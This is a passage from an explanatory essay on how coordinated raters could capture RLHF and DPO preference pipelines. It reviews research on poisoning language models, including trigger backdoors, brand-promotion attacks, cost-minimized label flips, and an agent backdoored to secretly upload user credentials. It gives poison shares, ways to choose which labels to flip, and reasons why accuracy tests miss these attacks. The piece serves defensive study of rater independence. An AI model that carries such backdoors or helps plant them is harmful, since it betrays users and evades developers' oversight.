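# Rater Independence as a Defence Against Capture of Human Feedback Pipelines

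## What is a human feedback pipeline, and what would it mean to capture one?

A human feedback pipeline is the chain of people, companies and software that uses human judgements of a chatbot's answers to change the chatbot. It starts with raters, mostly paid contractors and sometimes ordinary users, who read two answers to the same request and pick the better one. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025; November 2026 edition) gives the basic reason this works, which is that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. The method also works for questions that have no right answer and that no program can settle, because most people can still choose between two answers. *Lecture 8* of the accompanying course gives the examples of which of two poems is better and which tone is kinder.

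Raters therefore hold some power over the product. Someone who controls enough of their choices could steer a model that hundreds of millions of people consult. One obvious safeguard is to draw raters from different countries, employers and social circles. Whether that helps depends a good deal on how a single rater's choice affects the finished model.

### From one choice to a trained model

Suppose a parent asks a chatbot which infant formula to buy. The model, which can already follow instructions, produces two answers. Answer A explains that the main brands meet the same nutritional standards and suggests choosing by price. Answer B warmly recommends one brand. A rater reads both and picks A. The developer now has one preference comparison: a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected one. On many rating screens, the rater also marks how strong the preference is, on a five- or eight-point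 scale, but developers commonly reduce this to A or B before training.

With tens or hundreds of thousands of comparisons in hand, the developer trains a reward model. This is a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, r, which should be higher for answers that raters would prefer. The link between these scores and the raters' choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, an old statistical tool for ranking things from paired contests:

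P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

The predicted probability depends only on the gap between the two scores. If the reward model gives answer A a score of 2 and answer B a score of 1, the formula yields 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or about 0.73, so the model predicts that 73 raters in 100 would choose A. Equal scores give 0.5, and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Choices the model rated less probable have a larger effect on the scores, so at a gap of 1, a vote for B affects the gap almost three times as strongly as a vote for A.

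The formula describes real raters tolerably well. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) tested reward models from an early pipeline at the AI company Anthropic by comparing the models' predictions with raters' choices held back from training. Models trained only on helpfulness comparisons matched the formula's curve closely, while models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly under-confident.

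In the last stage, the language model writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In this last stage the reward model replaces the raters, including on prompts unlike any they saw. So if the raters' choices trained the reward model to give high scores to warm recommendations of one brand, the language model can learn to recommend that brand warmly for prams and car seats too, even if no rater saw an answer about either.

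Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of each chosen answer relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the starting model. DPO still uses the Bradley-Terry formula, but a bad comparison now affects the language model directly.

### Who does the rating in 2026

AI developers employ few raters themselves and mostly buy the work from vendors such as Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor, which recruit and manage raters for them. *The work of helping AI destroy work* (The Star, 2026) reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, though by no means all of them compare answers. For *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) obtained internal documents on work for OpenAI, one of which mentions projects with more than ten thousand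 contractors.

It is harder to say how much of a current model's training rests on human comparisons, because two cheaper sources of training signal are now also in use. These are AI feedback, in which a language model makes the comparison, and tasks that can be checked automatically, such as writing a program that either runs or doesn't. Lambert puts the price of one human comparison at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, against less than a cent for an AI judgement. The open datasets reflect that difference. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a rhetorical tic in scientific writing, examined four of them. Language models had rated the two larger ones, with 61,000 and 270,000 pairs, and people had rated the two smaller ones, with 7,000 and 22,000. Four datasets picked for another purpose are only a hint about the field and give little evidence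 about the big laboratories' private data.

Vendors' work has also changed. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese-language feature on contractors, describes the industry's worry that chatbots trained on ratings had become good at sounding clever without being reliable. Developers responded by paying professionals billions of dollars to write detailed criteria for good work in their fields. A model's answers then have to meet those criteria.

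Human comparison nonetheless remains in use. In January, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), two of whose four authors work at Anthropic, reported that post-training (everything done to a model after its initial training on bulk text) had moved well beyond human feedback alone, but that such feedback "continues to play a central role". *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) also describes most providers as heavily dependent on RLHF, and criticises how little they disclose. In *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, Cox (2026) reported that hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the replies, partly to make the chatbot flatter users less. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review.

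Nobody outside the laboratories can say what percentage of the training signal comes from human comparisons, and Lambert calls the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models unknown. Human comparisons are probably a minority of the signal by volume. They matter most where no automatic check applies, such as in tone, deference, what to recommend and how to handle a disputed subject. Someone trying to make a chatbot serve their own ends would probably want to influence those same areas.

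### Capture, and two things that resemble it

Capture means control over enough of the feedback process to make the trained model serve the controller's aims. The controller might be a company, a government or a political movement. It might bribe raters, place its own people among them, run many accounts or pressure a vendor. A coalition is a group of raters or accounts that follow one plan, even if one person runs them all, as when someone operates forty accounts.

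How much is "enough" in that definition depends on the aim. Making a model worse at everything takes a lot of bad data, and any routine test would reveal the damage. A narrower aim, such as favouring one brand of infant formula, should take far less bad data.

Suppose a developer finds that a rater chose answer B, the warm plug for a single brand. The rater may have been tired and clicked at random. Across thousands of comparisons, this kind of noise largely cancels out, so it makes the reward model less certain but doesn't bias it. Or the rater may have honestly liked B because it sounded confident and gave a straight reply. If many raters share that weakness (a later section discusses how far they do), their errors all favour the same kind of answer, and more data of the same sort only reinforces the mistake in the reward model. Or the brand's owner may have paid for the choice. Coordinated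 manipulation like this also biases the reward model in one direction, but someone has chosen that direction deliberately. The coalition can target the few prompts that matter to it, look ordinary on all the others, and change its plan if the developer changes the rules.

In the data, a manipulated choice looks the same as an honest error, because both appear as a row recording that the rater preferred response B. Disagreement is also common among raters who aren't manipulating anything. On a sample of about 320 comparisons, Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's own researchers agreed with the hired raters only about 63% of the time, where coin-flipping would give 50%. Since people who presumably all meant well disagreed on more than a third of the choices, a single odd choice is not evidence of manipulation. Telling manipulation from honest error takes a pattern across many choices,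 or knowledge about the raters from outside the data.

### Three ways for raters to be independent

Two raters' errors are statistically independent if knowing that one rater got a comparison wrong doesn't help you predict whether the other did. A developer can't observe this directly, but it can keep the raters' circumstances separate in the hope that their errors and loyalties will be independent.

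Geographic independence means that raters live in different countries, so they don't all share a government, legal system or national press. Organizational independence means that they work for different employers or through different vendors and platforms, so they don't all share a manager, instruction sheet or payroll. Social independence means that they don't know one another and don't discuss the work with each other.

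Anthropic's 2022 project had little of any of these. Bai and colleagues recruited US-based workers on Amazon's gig platform Mechanical Turk. They had also tried its international workforce, but spot checks suggested that the quality was considerably lower. Mechanical Turk supplied about 80% of the data, and a second platform, Upwork, supplied much of the rest. The researchers also invited their preferred workers into a shared Slack channel so that they could hear about problems and pay people fairly. This shows that ordinary good management can work against independence, since a developer who wants reliable raters tends to end up with a small, familiar group in one place. Nothing here suggests that anything went wrong in this project.

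The industry has become much larger since then, but not obviously more separate. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), relaying figures from the news site The Information, lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among Mercor's main customers. One vendor's workforce may therefore have shaped part of the behaviour of three rival chatbots. The contractors Cox interviewed described Slack channels where people post doubtful cases and ask one another for advice.

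### Dilution and cross-checking

Independence can protect a pipeline in two quite different ways, and most of what follows depends on keeping them apart.

Dilution is the protection that comes from each rater supplying only a small share of the data. Suppose that 73% of honest raters prefer answer A, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1 in the earlier formula. If one rater in a hundred always votes for B, the gap falls to about 0.96, and nobody will notice the difference. If thirty in a hundred collude to do so, it falls to about 0.05, and the reward model scores the two answers almost equally. One of Cox's sources, who had worked for several AI companies, admitted to sometimes picking the worst answer on purpose, but with hundreds of others rating too was "not sure how much of a difference it actually makes". Independence contributes to dilution by keeping any one controller's share small,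 since a hundred raters who take orders from the same manager do not dilute that manager's influence.

Cross-checking means having several raters judge the same comparison, so that honest raters can outvote a bad one and the developer can investigate the disagreement. If a coalition holds 10% of the rater pool (all the people or accounts from which a project draws its raters) and the developer assigns three raters at random to each comparison, the coalition has a majority on only 2.8% of comparisons. If the three raters instead always come from the same office, and the coalition has captured one office in ten, it has a majority on the full 10%, and the second and third ratings add no protection. Cross-checking is also the more demanding of the two protections, because it needs raters who differ in their mistakes as well as in their loyalties.

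A pipeline includes cross-checking only if its designers pay for it, and the designers of some well-known pipelines did not. Anthropic's dataset of about 162,000 comparisons, known as HH-RLHF (for "helpful and harmless"), became a standard test bed. Rando and Tramèr (2023) point out in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* that for each entry a single person both wrote the prompt and ranked the two answers. No second rater judged the same pair, so the dataset contains no record of disagreement between raters.

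A reward model pools similar prompts, so raters weakly check one another even here. Honest choices about infant formula in one conversation partly offset dishonest ones in another. But a rater who also writes the prompts can avoid this check, for instance by adding an unusual word that appears in nobody else's data. Rando and Tramèr simulated this kind of tampering with training data, known as poisoning, and damaged the reward model's judgement of prompts containing the word by corrupting 0.5% of the comparisons. When Bai and colleagues reviewed their workforce, roughly 20 people had produced about 80% of the data. That is about 4% each, or about eight times the share corrupted in the simulation.

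Rando and Tramèr suggest having one person write the prompt and another rank the answers. Lambert mentions the same idea as a possible remedy for flattery, but notes that in a conversation of several turns, someone has to choose an answer on the spot before the conversation can continue. Having several raters judge each comparison is simpler but costs more money. At one to ten dollars per judgement, a dataset the size of HH-RLHF would cost roughly $160,000 to $1.6 million today with one rater per comparison, and three times that with three. A developer who spreads single judgements over five countries and four vendors avoids paying for repeats and may get good dilution, but gets almost no cross-checking because no two raters see the same pair of answers.

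## How much poisoned preference data does it take to change a model?

Dilution only helps if the attacker controls too little of the data to change the model. Since 2023, researchers have tried to measure how little that is by corrupting known fractions of public preference datasets and training models on them. Their estimates range from 0.5% to 50% of the data, mostly because the studies differ in what the attacker wants, how much the attacker knows, and which stage of training they measured.

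Most of these experiments use label flips, in which the attacker records the worse answer as the winner. Any rater can do that. A few also let the attacker write answers, which requires access that most raters don't have. Many of the experiments use triggered attacks (also called backdoors), which change the model's behaviour only when a chosen word or feature appears in the prompt.

### A trigger word in 212 comparisons

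Later studies mostly compare their results with those of a 2023 experiment by Rando and Tramèr. They added a trigger word to the prompts in a random subset of the roughly 42,500 harmlessness comparisons in HH-RLHF, and flipped the labels in that subset so that the more harmful answer won. They then trained reward models with 7 and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, and the usual measure of its size) and checked how often each model scored the safer of two answers higher.

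Reward models trained on clean data got about 75% of test pairs right, with or without the trigger. With 212 poisoned comparisons, or 0.5% of the total, accuracy on triggered prompts fell to about 44%. (One line of the paper misprints this share as 0.05%.) On prompts without the trigger, accuracy stayed at 74% to 75% even at 10% poison, so a developer running the usual test would not have noticed the poisoning.

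An accuracy of 44% on triggered prompts is a weak result for the attacker, because random guessing would give 50%. The reward model mostly fails to distinguish safe answers from harmful ones on these prompts, and favours the harmful ones only slightly. It takes more poisoned data to reverse the scores properly. At 5% poison, accuracy on triggered prompts was about 28%, so the harmful answer scored higher in nearly three pairs out of four. Doubling the poison to 10% barely changed that.

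Rando and Tramèr then used these reward models to train chatbots, which they tested on 224 prompts with and without the trigger. The trigger made the chatbots give harmful answers across topics only when about 5% of the data was poisoned, ten times the share that had damaged the reward model. This threshold was the same for the 7-billion-parameter and 13-billion-parameter chatbots.

The reinforcement learning stage is harder to poison because the chatbot learns from its own answers, which the attacker does not directly control. Even when a prompt contains the trigger, a chatbot already trained on mostly harmless conversations will usually write something harmless. For the attack to work, the chatbot must produce harmful answers by chance, and the reward model must score them clearly above the harmless ones, often enough to change what the chatbot usually writes. More poisoned data makes the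 reward model's reversed scores more confident. It also puts more triggered prompts into the training run, because the experiment assumed that the developer reuses the raters' prompts. Rando and Tramèr also suspect that RLHF tolerates bad labels because honest raters already disagree so much, but they did not test this.

The 5% threshold depends on the set-up. When the chatbot trained on the reinforcement learning data twice instead of once, 3% was enough for a weaker version of the attack. It was also enough when the researchers poisoned only conversations about murder, though the trigger then worked well on murder and poorly on other harmful subjects. A narrower attack therefore needs less poisoned data, but the reduction here was only from 5% to 3%.

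Whether an attacker could realistically poison 5% of the data depends on how the comparisons are divided among raters. Rando and Tramèr say that 5%, about 2,100 comparisons in this dataset, may be impractical for a real attacker. But two of the busiest raters in Anthropic's 2022 workforce, at about 4% of the data each, would have supplied more than that.

### Promoting a brand without a trigger

In *Best-of-Venom* (2024), Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues tried to make a chatbot promote a product or a cause in all its answers. They chose six targets, including Coca Cola, Pfizer and refugees, and ran separate attacks to get favourable and unfavourable mentions of each, using two datasets, for a total of 24 attacks.

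This attacker could write answers. A language model rewrote good answers to slip the name in. The researchers added 3,500 of the resulting comparisons to 349,000 comparisons drawn from Reddit votes (1%), and 2,000 to about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons from HH-RLHF (4.6%). They also added rewritten answers to the example conversations that the chatbot imitates before any reinforcement learning. The rewritten answers made up 5.1% and 2.3% of those examples, respectively.

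The reward models' accuracy on clean comparisons stayed at about 72% on HH-RLHF and 73% on the Reddit data. The last stage used a simple form of reinforcement learning, in which the chatbot writes 32 answers to each prompt, the reward model picks the best, and the chatbot trains on the winners. After three rounds, 18 of the 24 attacks had worked, meaning that the wanted mentions were increasing and appeared in at least 10% of answers. In ten of the twelve favourable attacks, the chatbot praised the name in at least 95% of its answers. Unfavourable mentions were harder to produce, and five of the attacks aimed at them ended with such mentions in 3% of answers or less.

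Here reinforcement learning amplified the poison, whereas Rando and Tramèr had found that reinforcement learning resisted it. The example conversations probably explain much of the difference. A chatbot trained to imitate answers that mention Pfizer will sometimes mention Pfizer itself, so 32 attempts often include a mention for the reward model to pick. The attack succeeded in every case where the chatbot produced the wanted mention more than 5.3% of the time before reinforcement learning began. When Baumgärtner and colleagues used a clean reward model to choose among the poisoned chatbot's answers, few mentions got through in the early rounds. They recommend taking the example conversations and the comparisons from different sources, a form of organizational independence that costs a developer very little.

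Most of the successful attacks would not have stayed hidden. A chatbot that praises Pfizer in 95% of its answers, whatever the question, would pass the accuracy test, but the first employee to chat with it would notice the bias.

### Poisoning DPO

DPO lacks the separate stage that protected Rando and Tramèr's chatbots, so one would expect it to need less poisoned data. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues tested this in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?* (2025), using the same harmlessness comparisons and three models of about 7 billion parameters. They report a headline figure of 0.5% poisoned data.

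When the researchers picked the comparisons to poison at random, DPO needed 4% to 5%, about the same as RLHF. To get down to 0.5%, they first trained a copy of the model on clean data, used it to find the comparisons in which the winner beat the loser by the widest margin, and poisoned those. A rater doesn't have the trained copy and can't choose comparisons from the whole dataset. The best comparisons to poison also differed between models. The best 0.5% for Mistral and for Gemma had 22% in common, and Llama 2's had almost no overlap with either.

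Even with the chosen comparisons, poisoning 0.5% of the data worked only with long training. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of Llama 2's answers to triggered prompts on a scale of 1 to 5. After two passes through the data, the rating was 2.09, not really different from the 1.99 for the same number of random comparisons. After five passes it was 3.42, about the same as with 4% random poison. On Mistral, 0.5% had a modest effect and 1% a strong one. It would be fairer to say that an attacker with inside knowledge needs to poison between 0.5% and 1% of the data, rather than 0.5%.

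Without a trigger, an attacker has to poison far more of the data. Flipping 25% of the labels, again chosen with the help of the clean copy, did as much damage as flipping 50% at random. Labels that are wrong half the time at random carry no information about which answer is better, so an attack at that level erases the safety training, which is much cruder than steering it. Pathmanathan and colleagues call 25% impractical.

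The broadest survey is *POISONBENCH*, for which Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025) trained 22 models with DPO. In one set of attacks, they poisoned 3% of HH-RLHF so that a short, ordinary question at the end of a prompt would make the model mention Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration. As in *Best-of-Venom*, the attacker rewrote answers to include the target. With the same 3% of poison, the increase in the percentage of answers mentioning the target, averaged over the four targets, ranged from 0.67 points for Yi-1.5-9b to 81.9 points for Qwen-1.5-14b.

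Nobody has a good explanation for this range. Model size doesn't account for it. In the Qwen-2.5 family, the attack's average success rose from 8 points in the smallest model to 78 in the 14-billion-parameter model, then fell to 54 at 32 billion, and the larger of the two Yi models was slightly harder to poison than the smaller. Results also varied within a single model. Poisoning raised the share of Llama-3-8b's answers that mentioned Trump by 86 percentage points, but the share that mentioned Tesla by less than 6. When the researchers used an out-of-place word as the trigger instead of the ordinary question, the Tesla increase rose to 97 points. The share of poisoned data is therefore a poor guide to danger unless one also knows the model, the attacker's aim and the trigger.

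In further attacks, Fu and colleagues poisoned 5% of a different dataset to make answers worse in a particular respect whenever the trigger appeared. Helpfulness scores from an automatic grader dropped by 21 to 58 points, depending on the model, while honesty scores dropped by 12 at most. Without the trigger, most poisoned models stayed within two points of clean ones. Models trained to give bad answers when the prompt gave the current year as 2024 or 2025 also did so for 2026 and 2027, which never appeared in the data. A version of DPO designed for noisy labels made hardly any difference.

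### Small doses do very little

Fu and colleagues also varied the poisoned share between 0.01% and 5%. They describe the effect as log-linear and conclude that even a minimal amount of poison can change a model substantially. Their own fitted equations suggest something more reassuring. For Llama-3-8b and Tesla, the fit is

log f = 143.37 r − 7.41

where f is the fraction of answers that mention Tesla and r is the poisoned fraction of the data. It is the effect that has a logarithm here, and the share doesn't. Reading it as a natural logarithm (which roughly reproduces the result of the main experiment at 3%), every additional percentage point of poison multiplies the mentions by about 4.2:

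| Poisoned share | Predicted share of answers that mention Tesla |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.06% |
| 0.1% | 0.07% |
| 1% | 0.25% |
| 3% | 4.5% |
| 5% | 79% |

On this curve, poisoning a tenth of a percent of the data has almost no effect, and nearly all of the effect comes from the last two percentage points. If the curve holds, dilution would help a lot, because cutting an attacker's share of the data from 5% to 1% would cut the effect about 300-fold. The next section covers whether adding honest raters does dilute the attack in this way, or whether an attacker needs a fixed number of comparisons however large the dataset is.

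The exponential fit calls for some caution because the real curve must flatten out before it reaches 100%, yet for the same model and Trump the equation already predicts about 190% at 3% poison. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama and Tesla, though, the line fits closely, and the fits for Phi-2, a smaller model, have the same shape with a gentler slope.

### Random flips and chosen flips

The cases so far involve a deliberate attacker. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested the effect of random errors instead. Wu flipped 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the labels at random in the full set of 160,800 HH-RLHF training comparisons, then trained reward models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters on the result.

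Wu tracked the average gap between the scores of the better and the worse answer, which a chatbot later learns from. For the small model, the gap halved when 16.3% of the labels were wrong. For the larger one, it halved at 32.6%. The Bradley-Terry formula from the previous section gives a similar figure. If 73% of honest raters prefer answer A, the score gap is 1. Flipping 23.5% of the labels at random lowers A's support in the data to 62%, which halves the gap to 0.5.

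Accuracy barely reflects any of this. It fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels flipped, and the small model still got over 61% of pairs right with 30% flipped. Accuracy measures only which answer scored higher, so the gap between the scores can shrink a lot before the order changes. In a follow-up test, Wu had the reward models pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. The model trained with half its labels flipped picked no better than chance, as judged by a clean reward model. But the scores it gave its own picks kept rising as the number of answers grew, so a developer who watched only those scores would have thought all was well.

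Random label flips weaken the reward model but don't bias it in any particular direction. As more labels were flipped, confident correct verdicts became rarer, but confident wrong ones did not become more common. The correlation between an answer's length and its score also rose, from 0.16 to 0.29 at 30% flips.

The effect of an attack depends heavily on which labels the attacker flips. Wu compared three ways of flipping 30% of the labels. Random flips changed the small model's verdict on about 20% of test pairs, flips on the clearest comparisons changed 23%, and flips on the closest calls changed 40%, nearly as many as flipping half of all the labels at random. Wu attributes this to close calls supplying a disproportionate part of what the reward model learns. This makes dishonest raters harder to catch, because a wrong vote on a close call is the easiest kind to pass off as an honest opinion.

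An attacker who wants a specific change has to choose labels differently. In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) set out to make a chatbot's answers longer, which would raise costs for customers who pay by length. They flipped 5% of the labels in a safety dataset, all from comparisons that the shorter answer had won. To leave the safety training intact, they kept to comparisons that a clean reward model scored as close, and from those they took the ones with the largest difference in length. The resulting chatbot gave a longer answer than the clean one to 73% of prompts, and the average answer grew from 63 to 86 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). When the researchers instead picked at random among the comparisons that the shorter answer had won, the chatbot gave a longer answer than the clean one to 57% of prompts.

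The reward model's accuracy at telling safe answers from harmful ones fell from 69.9% to 69.0%, a drop few developers would investigate. But the share of harmful answers from the finished chatbot rose from 7.4% to 9.9%. With randomly picked flips, it rose to 13.7%, though accuracy was practically unchanged. So the careful attack achieved more of its intended effect with less collateral damage, and the accuracy test gave little warning in either case.

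Wang and colleagues also used 5% flips, without a trigger, to promote exclamation marks, and the rate at which these appeared in answers rose from 1.7% to 76.3%. Pathmanathan and colleagues needed 25% to get harmful answers without a trigger. The most likely explanation for the difference is how much the rest of the data opposes the attacker. Honest raters in a safety project vote against harmful answers thousands of times, and an attacker has to outweigh those votes. Honest raters have no particular view on exclamation marks, so a few percent of consistent votes can be enough. If that is right, attackers can most easily capture preferences on matters that honest raters don't care about either way, which could well include a mild preference for one brand of infant formula.

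There is no general rule for picking the most damaging comparisons. Close comparisons did the most harm in Wu's test and helped Wang and colleagues avoid detection. Pathmanathan and colleagues got their best results from the clearest comparisons, whereas Rando and Tramèr found that these worked about as well as random ones. In every method that beat random selection, the attacker could look through the whole dataset and run a trained model on it. A vendor or an employee of the developer might be able to do that, but an ordinary rater sees only the comparisons they are given.

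### What the theory of minimum-cost flipping proves

Experiments can only show that a particular attack worked at a particular price. Two recent papers ask for the lowest possible price.

*Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (Kusaka, Saito and colleagues, 2025) starts from a simplified reward model that scores an answer by adding up weighted features. Suppose its only feature is warmth. Flipping the label on one comparison whose answers differ by four units of warmth then has the same effect as flipping the labels on four comparisons whose answers differ by one unit. An attacker could therefore replace forty flips of the smaller kind with ten of the larger and produce exactly the same reward model.

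Real reward models have thousands of features, and the cheaper set of flips has to match the original one's total pull on every one of them. Written out, the condition is

Φζ = Φ(θ_A − θ_O)

Here Φ lists how the two answers in each comparison differ on each feature, θ_O holds the honest labels, θ_A holds the labels the attacker first planned, and ζ is the smaller set of label changes. If there are many more comparisons than features, many values of ζ satisfy this condition, and a standard optimization program can find the smallest. Kusaka and colleagues prove lower and upper bounds on its size. They also prove that adding features to this kind of reward model never reduces the label changes the attack needs.

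In practice, the method moderately reduced the number of flipped labels needed. The researchers took Wang and colleagues' attack on answer length, which flipped 5% of labels, and looked for equivalent attacks with fewer flips. On a dataset of about 74,000 comparisons, they needed 8% to 13% fewer, depending on the model. On the 160,800 comparisons of HH-RLHF, they needed 20% to 30% fewer, or 3.5% to 4% of labels instead of 5%. They found no reduction on a dataset of 3,820 comparisons, which had fewer comparisons than the models have features once some were set aside for testing. The attack with fewer flips on HH-RLHF was also weaker. In the case with the largest reduction, answers grew by 27% instead of 55%. The method also assumes an attacker who can see all the labels and knows the reward model's features, so ordinary raters couldn't achieve these reductions.

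*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) studies DPO, again in a simplified form. Its central result is that flipping a given label always pushes training in the same direction and by the same amount, whatever state the model is in. Each possible flip is like an arrow of fixed length and direction, and the attacker needs to choose a set of arrows that, laid end to end, lead from the honest model to the one the attacker wants.

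This gives a minimum number of flips. No arrow is longer than 2β, where β is a DPO setting that controls how strongly the preferences count in training, so the attacker needs at least g/(2β) flips to cover a distance g, even if all the arrows point toward the target. With β at 0.1 and a distance of 10, that is 50 flips. Usually the arrows point in different directions, and the attacker needs more. Yang and colleagues use this to derive certificates, which are conditions under which no set of K flips can reach the target.

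A developer that relies on independent raters, and knows that no coalition can control more than K comparisons, could use a certificate like this to check whether K is enough to cause a given kind of damage. For now the proof covers only the simplified models. In a full neural network, the effect of a flip changes during training. The tests on real data used 50 and 401 comparisons, with planted attacks of seven or ten flips that the researchers knew to be possible. A failed certificate also doesn't mean that an attack exists. The more serious gap is that no formula gives K, because it depends on who the raters are and whom they answer to.

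### Shares and warning signs

The shares below come from different models and datasets, so they are rough orders of magnitude. The last column refers to the usual test of how often a model ranks clean comparisons correctly.

| Aim of the attack | Share of comparisons needed | Would an ordinary accuracy test notice? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruin a reward model's judgement of prompts with a trigger | 0.5% | No | Rando and Tramèr |
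| Unlock harmful answers with a trigger, after RLHF | About 5%; 3% for one topic or with longer training | No | Rando and Tramèr |
| Unlock harmful answers with a trigger, after DPO | 4–5% at random; 0.5–1% with inside knowledge | Probably not, as ordinary tests don't contain the trigger | Pathmanathan and colleagues |
| Mention a brand or politician when a trigger appears | 3%, with success from under 1 to over 80 points | Probably not; most models behave normally without the trigger | Fu and colleagues |
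| Praise or criticise a name in all answers | 1–4.6%, plus poisoned example conversations | No, but anyone reading the answers would | Baumgärtner and colleagues |
| Make answers longer | 5%, chosen; 3.5–4.6% with cost-minimized flips | Hardly, with a drop of about one point | Wang and colleagues; Kusaka and colleagues |
| Halve the reward signal | 16–33% at random | Only slightly | Wu |
| Make answers harmful without a trigger | 25% chosen, or 50% at random | Almost certainly at 50%, where the labels are pure noise | Pathmanathan and colleagues |

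## Does adding honest raters dilute an attack?

Suppose an attacker has supplied 212 of a developer's 42,500 comparisons, or 0.5%, the share that spoiled a reward model's judgement of triggered prompts in the 2023 experiment. The developer then hires many more raters, all honest, and ends up with 425,000 comparisons. The attacker's share has dropped to 0.05%, but the 212 bad comparisons remain. If what the model learns depends on the share of bad comparisons, the attack is probably now too weak to matter, but if it depends on their number, the extra raters made no difference.

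Since October 2025, three groups have compared the two possibilities. None of them trained models on preference comparisons, so their results apply to rater pools only by analogy.

### A fixed number of poisoned examples

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) first studied pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of general text. They pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the text to teach the models to produce gibberish after a trigger. The largest model trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked about equally well at every model size with 250, even though these made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's text.

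Larger models also learn more from each example, which could have happened to offset the extra clean data. To check, the researchers trained models of the two smaller sizes on either half or double the usual amount of text, and the attack worked about as well as before.

They found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where a finished model trains further on example conversations. Here the trigger made an 8-billion-parameter Llama model comply with harmful requests. The researchers varied the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples and fitted an equation to the results:

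success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

Here n is the size of the dataset and β is the number of poisoned examples. By this equation, an attacker who wants 80% success needs about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. Souly and colleagues warn that other equations would fit about as well, but in any that did, the number of poisoned examples needed would also have to rise very little as the dataset grows.

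The extra clean data was ordinary harmless conversations without the trigger, so nothing in it contradicted the attack. But when the model trained on about 100,000 more clean examples afterwards, the attack almost never worked.

Saving a trusted batch of honest comparisons for the end of training may not remove an attack. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned 0.1% of a 4-billion-parameter model's pretraining text so that it would run an attacker's command when a trigger appeared. After fine-tuning, the model ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.0% of test prompts. DPO on clean safety comparisons from HH-RLHF then lowered this only to 91.3%.

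Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) ran the second test of whether an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned examples or their share of the data, in *SilentCall*. They fine-tuned an agent, a model that carries out tasks by running commands, to secretly upload its user's credentials once the system date reached 2026. In 161 training runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, they varied the number of poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and clean ones from 795 to 3,181. A run succeeded if the agent sent the credentials on at least 90% of triggered requests. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even where they made up 49% of the data. Success became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples.

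An attack with too few poisoned examples fails even if they make up a large share of the data. Pallakonda and colleagues also conclude that a bigger clean dataset doesn't protect against a fixed number of poisoned examples, but their evidence for that is weaker. The amount of clean data varied only fourfold, and every run with less than 15% poison had fewer than about 560 poisoned examples, which was too few for the attack to work at any share. The runs therefore don't show what 1,000 poisoned examples would do among 100,000 clean ones.

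The number of poisoned examples an attack needs also varies, from about 30 to about 1,000, depending on the behaviour, the model and the training method. Chance affects the success rate too. In four runs that used 2,000 poisoned and 2,386 clean examples and differed only in their random seed, the attack worked on between 23% and 99.7% of triggered requests.

Clean data even helped the attacker in these runs. When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of 36 successful attacks had almost no effect without the trigger. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, this was true of only 7 of 27, and the rest would have been much easier to notice.

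### When clean data strengthens the attack

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) describes cases in which a poisoning attack works only after someone adds clean data. The researchers told a language model to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no words, but a model's output can carry statistical traces of its instructions, and a copy of the same model can pick up these traces in training. A fresh copy trained on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the original model had written without the German instruction, for other users or for no named user. After training on the mixture, the copy answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't. Training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of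 steps produced no German.

The effect also occurs without hidden traces in numbers. In another test, the same model took on a 19th-century persona in only 8.1% of its answers to Michael after training on 600 answers that gave him archaic bird names. Mixing in 20,000 answers that gave other users current bird names raised this to 71.9%.

Clarke and colleagues explain this with a small regression model. Each poisoned example has two features that could account for the German: the task, which is to continue a list of numbers, and the trigger, which is Michael's name. In simplified form,

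amount of German = b_task × u + b_trigger × v

where u and v measure how strongly the task and the name are present. Training looks for values of b_task and b_trigger that fit the examples, with a penalty on large values because fine-tuning tends to keep a model close to where it started.

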